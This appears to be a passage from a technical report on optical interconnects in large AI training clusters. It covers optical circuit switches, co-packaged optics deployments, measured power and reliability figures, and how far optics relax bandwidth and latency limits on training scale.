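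Google uses 48 such switches to join 4,096 of its TPU v4 chips, as *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) notes. Each of the 64 racks holds a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips wired together with copper. Each cube has 96 optical links, 16 on each face. Matching links on opposite faces go to the same switch, so there are 48 switches. Google can turn the mirrors to join the cubes into larger blocks of different shapes or to replace a broken rack with a spare.

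The main drawback of these mirror-based switches is that each input connects to only one output at a time, and moving the mirrors typically takes milliseconds. Google therefore sets the connections before a training run and, according to *ACOS* (2026), leaves them unchanged until the run ends. Fixed connections suit training because the chips exchange data in the same pattern at every update.

Researchers would like to change the layout of optical links during an exchange. If 1,024 chips form a fixed ring, combining their gradients takes on the order of 1,024 rounds of messages. *PCCL* (2025) proposes reconnecting the chips between rounds, which reduces the number of rounds to ten. With a delay of 5 microseconds per message, the ring would take about 5 milliseconds, so reconnecting would save time only if each change took less than about half a millisecond. Electronic switches can already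 run exchanges with few rounds, so the scheme would mostly remove a disadvantage of optical switches.

### What data centres use in 2026

Google has used optical circuit switches the longest. It uses them in its TPU v4 systems and has also replaced the top layer of electronic switches in its general data-centre network with optical ones.

Nvidia's co-packaged switches are newer. In November 2026 Lambda, which rents out AI computing, announced that it had connected more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Quebec with Quantum-X switches. The companies call this the first large-scale deployment running production AI work (Rojas 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). The GPUs' combined peak speed equals that of roughly 23,000 H100s, less than 2% of Colossus 2's.

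Lambda compared NVIDIA's photonics switches with pluggable optics. According to Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches*, throughput was identical, and the photonics switches had 3.8% lower latency within a rack and 10.1% lower latency across a larger group of racks. Their optics ran at a median of 36°C, compared with 51°C for the pluggable optics. The announcement gives no measured power saving and no failure counts to support its figure of "up to 15x higher reliability".

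Nvidia's Ethernet version, Spectrum-X Photonics, entered full production by August 2026, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers*. Early adopters include Microsoft Azure, Oracle and CoreWeave. Broadcom's co-packaged switch, Bailly, carries 51.2 Tbit/s. In July, the analyst firm TrendForce said Broadcom was still making only limited shipments, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*. TrendForce said the share of optical parts that work and the capacity for advanced packaging could constrain both companies.

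The prototype design for Microsoft's microLED cable uses a 20 × 20 array of tiny LEDs, each sending 2 Gbit/s, to reach 800 Gbit/s. Microsoft estimates that the cable would use up to 68% less power than current optical cables and fail up to 100 times less often. According to Tom's Hardware, the company expects to commercialise it by late 2027.

### Measured savings and failures

The best public measurements come from Meta, which ran Broadcom's co-packaged switches next to pluggable modules. Converge Digest reports that the co-packaged optics used about 65% less power and went about five times as long between failures. In 15 million device-hours, they had no failures that technicians could not repair.

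A 65% saving in optics power is a much smaller share of a whole data centre's power. Nvidia estimates that a large AI site can have 2.4 million optical modules drawing 24 megawatts, more than 10% of the site's power, according to Optics & Photonics News. If optics use 10%, a 65% cut would free 6.5% of the site's power, enough to run about 7% more chips. Computing per watt currently improves by that much in under three months.

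Reliability may matter more, because one broken link can stall a training run on thousands of GPUs. Microsoft says that conventional optical links fail up to 100 times as often as copper. If a cluster has 100,000 links and each fails once every 5 million hours on average, the cluster has a link failure every 50 hours on average. If the links failed a fifth as often, the average interval would be 250 hours.

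Kohli and Teissier cite a rate of fewer than 66 unrepairable failures per billion hours for each 0.8 Tbit/s unit of Broadcom's switch. That limit equals about one failure per 15 million hours, roughly the length of Meta's failure-free test, so the true rate could be far lower or as much as three times higher. A 51.2 Tbit/s switch has 64 such units. At 66 failures per billion hours, a data centre with 1,000 of these switches would have an unrepairable failure about every ten days.

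Technicians can replace a broken pluggable module in place, but Yi and Wilkerson (2026), in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics*, warn that a fault in co-packaged optics may mean replacing the whole package. They also argue that heat from the chip disturbs the optics and that manufacturing losses compound across parts. If a package has 18 optical parts and each has a 98% chance of working after assembly, only about 70% of packages will have no faulty part.

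Yi and Wilkerson offer no failure data. Meta's tests suggest that co-packaged links fail less often, but do not establish how much each failure costs. Nvidia has reduced the problem by making the 18 light sources on its Quantum-X switch removable. Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Meta had run more than 50 million device-hours on a second generation of test systems and was still asking whether to deploy the technology widely.

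### More bandwidth, but almost the same delay

A signal in fibre takes about 5 nanoseconds per metre, so it takes about a microsecond to cross 100 metres and return. Signals in copper cables take about as long, so replacing a copper cable with a fibre of the same length saves almost no time.

For large training runs, the main benefit of optical links is that they can extend fast connections beyond one rack. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation, NVLink speed between all chips raised the bandwidth limit about 20-fold. Copper cannot provide this because it cannot reach across a building. Drew Alduino of Meta expects groups of more than 256 tightly connected chips to need optical links, and Huawei already connects 384.

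Optical links appear to need little extra power relative to the chips they connect. According to Nvidia's specifications, a B300 can transfer 7.2 Tbit/s in each direction over NVLink. Based on Kohli and Teissier's estimates, this would take 72 watts over copper, 115 watts over co-packaged optics and 194 watts over pluggable modules. Switching from copper would therefore add about 3% of the chip's maximum power draw of 1,400 watts with co-packaged optics, or 9% with pluggable modules. However, Nvidia's current co-packaged switches connect racks to each other and do not replace the copper NVLink cables inside each rack.

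Optical links do much less to relax the latency limit. Suppose network delay makes up half of the 9 microseconds that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow for each multiplication, and co-packaged optics cut the network delay by 10%, as in Lambda's best result. The total would fall to 8.55 microseconds, which would raise the largest possible training run by about 11%. Adding 100 metres of fibre to each exchange would cancel this gain.

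Faster links also do not reduce the number of layers and updates that must be computed in sequence, increase the useful batch size or let a chip read its own memory faster. Microsoft suggests that low-power optical links could eventually connect GPUs to much more memory than fits in their packages, but this would require new GPU and memory designs.
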